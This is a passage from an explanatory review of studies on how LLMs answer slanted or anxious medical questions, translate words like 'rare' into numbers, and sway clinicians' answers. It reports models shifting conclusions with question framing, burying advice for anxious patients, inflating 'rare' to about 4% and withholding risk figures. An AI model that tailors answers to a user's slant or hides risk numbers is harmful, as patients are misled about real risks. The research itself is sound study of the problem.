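Patients can slant a question without mentioning any risk figure. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave eight LLMs, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the abstracts of clinical trials. They asked about the treatment in a positive form (for example, "Does X work for Y?") or a negative one ("Does X not work for Y?"). Another LLM then judged what each answer concluded from the trials.

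Pairs of answers to the same positive question reached the same conclusion 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% when one question was positive and the other negative. The wording therefore added about 4 points of disagreement to the 24 points that occurred anyway. The models were given the same evidence each time, which may be why the effect was so much smaller than in Zhang and colleagues' test. The effect was no larger for questions in plain language than for technical ones.

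The difference grew to about 8 points in four-turn conversations, where the imaginary patient also mentioned a friend's experience and online testimonials, then announced a decision. Adding these remarks is closer to persuasion than to framing, but a worried patient may well talk to a chatbot that way.

Zuo and colleagues tested a stronger kind of slant, using simulated patients who believed in a wrong diagnosis and emphasised whatever supported it. This cut the accuracy of six older LLMs by 7 to 39 percentage points. Instructions to watch for bias helped only a little, but passing the whole conversation to a separate reasoning model for the final judgement recovered much of the lost accuracy.

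A patient's worry can also change the reply. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* describes how GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro answered imaginary patients with an unruptured aneurysm, a bulge in a brain artery. Some feared a rupture and others feared the treatment. Gemini began with its recommendation in 30% of replies to patients who feared treatment, but in 4.5% of replies to those who feared a rupture, which usually began by acknowledging the fear. A patient who stops reading early could miss the advice.

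### When an LLM explains "rare"

An LLM can distort a risk far more by translating a word into a number than by following a frame. In Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, four chatbots interpreted ten words for probability, including "rare" and "common". The researchers tested ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0, Grok 2.0 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in March 2025. When the chatbots had to give a single figure, they came closer to the public's understanding of the words than to the European Commission's guidance for medicine labels:

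| Word | European Commission guidance | Average of the four LLMs | Average of lay readers in earlier studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 0.01% to 0.1% | 4.2% | 10.0% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% to 1% | 11.8% | 17.6% |
| Common | 1% to 10% | 36.2% | 58.7% |

When a leaflet following the guidance calls a side effect rare, at most 1 in 1,000 people get it, but a patient who asked one of these chatbots might be told that about 42 in 1,000 do.

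The 4.2% for "rare" is an average of single estimates, which ranged from 1.6% for Grok to 6.0% for Gemini. Vanderbilt Health's summary of the study presents it as an upper limit, saying that "rare" meant up to 4% to the LLMs. Jackson and colleagues tested only how LLMs turn words into numbers, not whether a chatbot would call a 4% risk "rare" in its own advice. Using that word would make a side effect that is officially common sound negligible.

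When not instructed to give a number, ChatGPT-4o gave none in 93.5% of its replies and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave none in 30.9%. The odds of a reply without a number were 4.6 times as high when the question sounded anxious, and 3.3 times as high when the illness was severe. Without a number, the patients most likely to be frightened by a loss frame cannot work out how many people avoid the bad outcome.

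### What a reply does to the reader's decision

Researchers have studied how LLMs reply to frames much more than how people respond to those replies. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (Cheng, Chan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to studying those responses. Its 162 participants, who reported medical training or clinical experience, answered questions from the US medical licensing exam, read an LLM's analysis, and then kept or changed their answers.

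The LLMs' analyses raised participants' overall accuracy from 45.7% to 57.5%. Averaged over eight LLMs, participants changed 27.6% of their answers, including 2.8% that went from right to wrong. In one of those cases, a patient with earwax had reported hearing well. The LLM suggested that the wax might be causing unnoticed hearing loss, and the participant abandoned the correct answer. Cheng and colleagues see this as consistent with loss aversion, since the reply drew attention to a harm that the participant might overlook.

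The experiment didn't compare gain and loss frames, and some of the harm came from the LLM giving wrong answers. Participants who started with the right answer switched to a wrong one 10.3% of the time when the LLM's answer was wrong and 5.6% of the time when it was right. But the 5.6% means that misleading emphasis still swayed some readers when the LLM's conclusion was correct.

Cheng and colleagues had several LLMs write up the same set of medical claims, to separate the effect of wording from that of the facts. Another LLM then read each version twice, once as a rational decision-maker and once as a person with common biases. Its answers differed between the two roles in 1.1% of cases when GPT-5.1 had written the text and in 14.6% when the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had. Because the prompt told the LLM to be biased in the second role, these figures are more useful for comparing the LLMs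 that wrote the text than for predicting how often a real doctor would go wrong.
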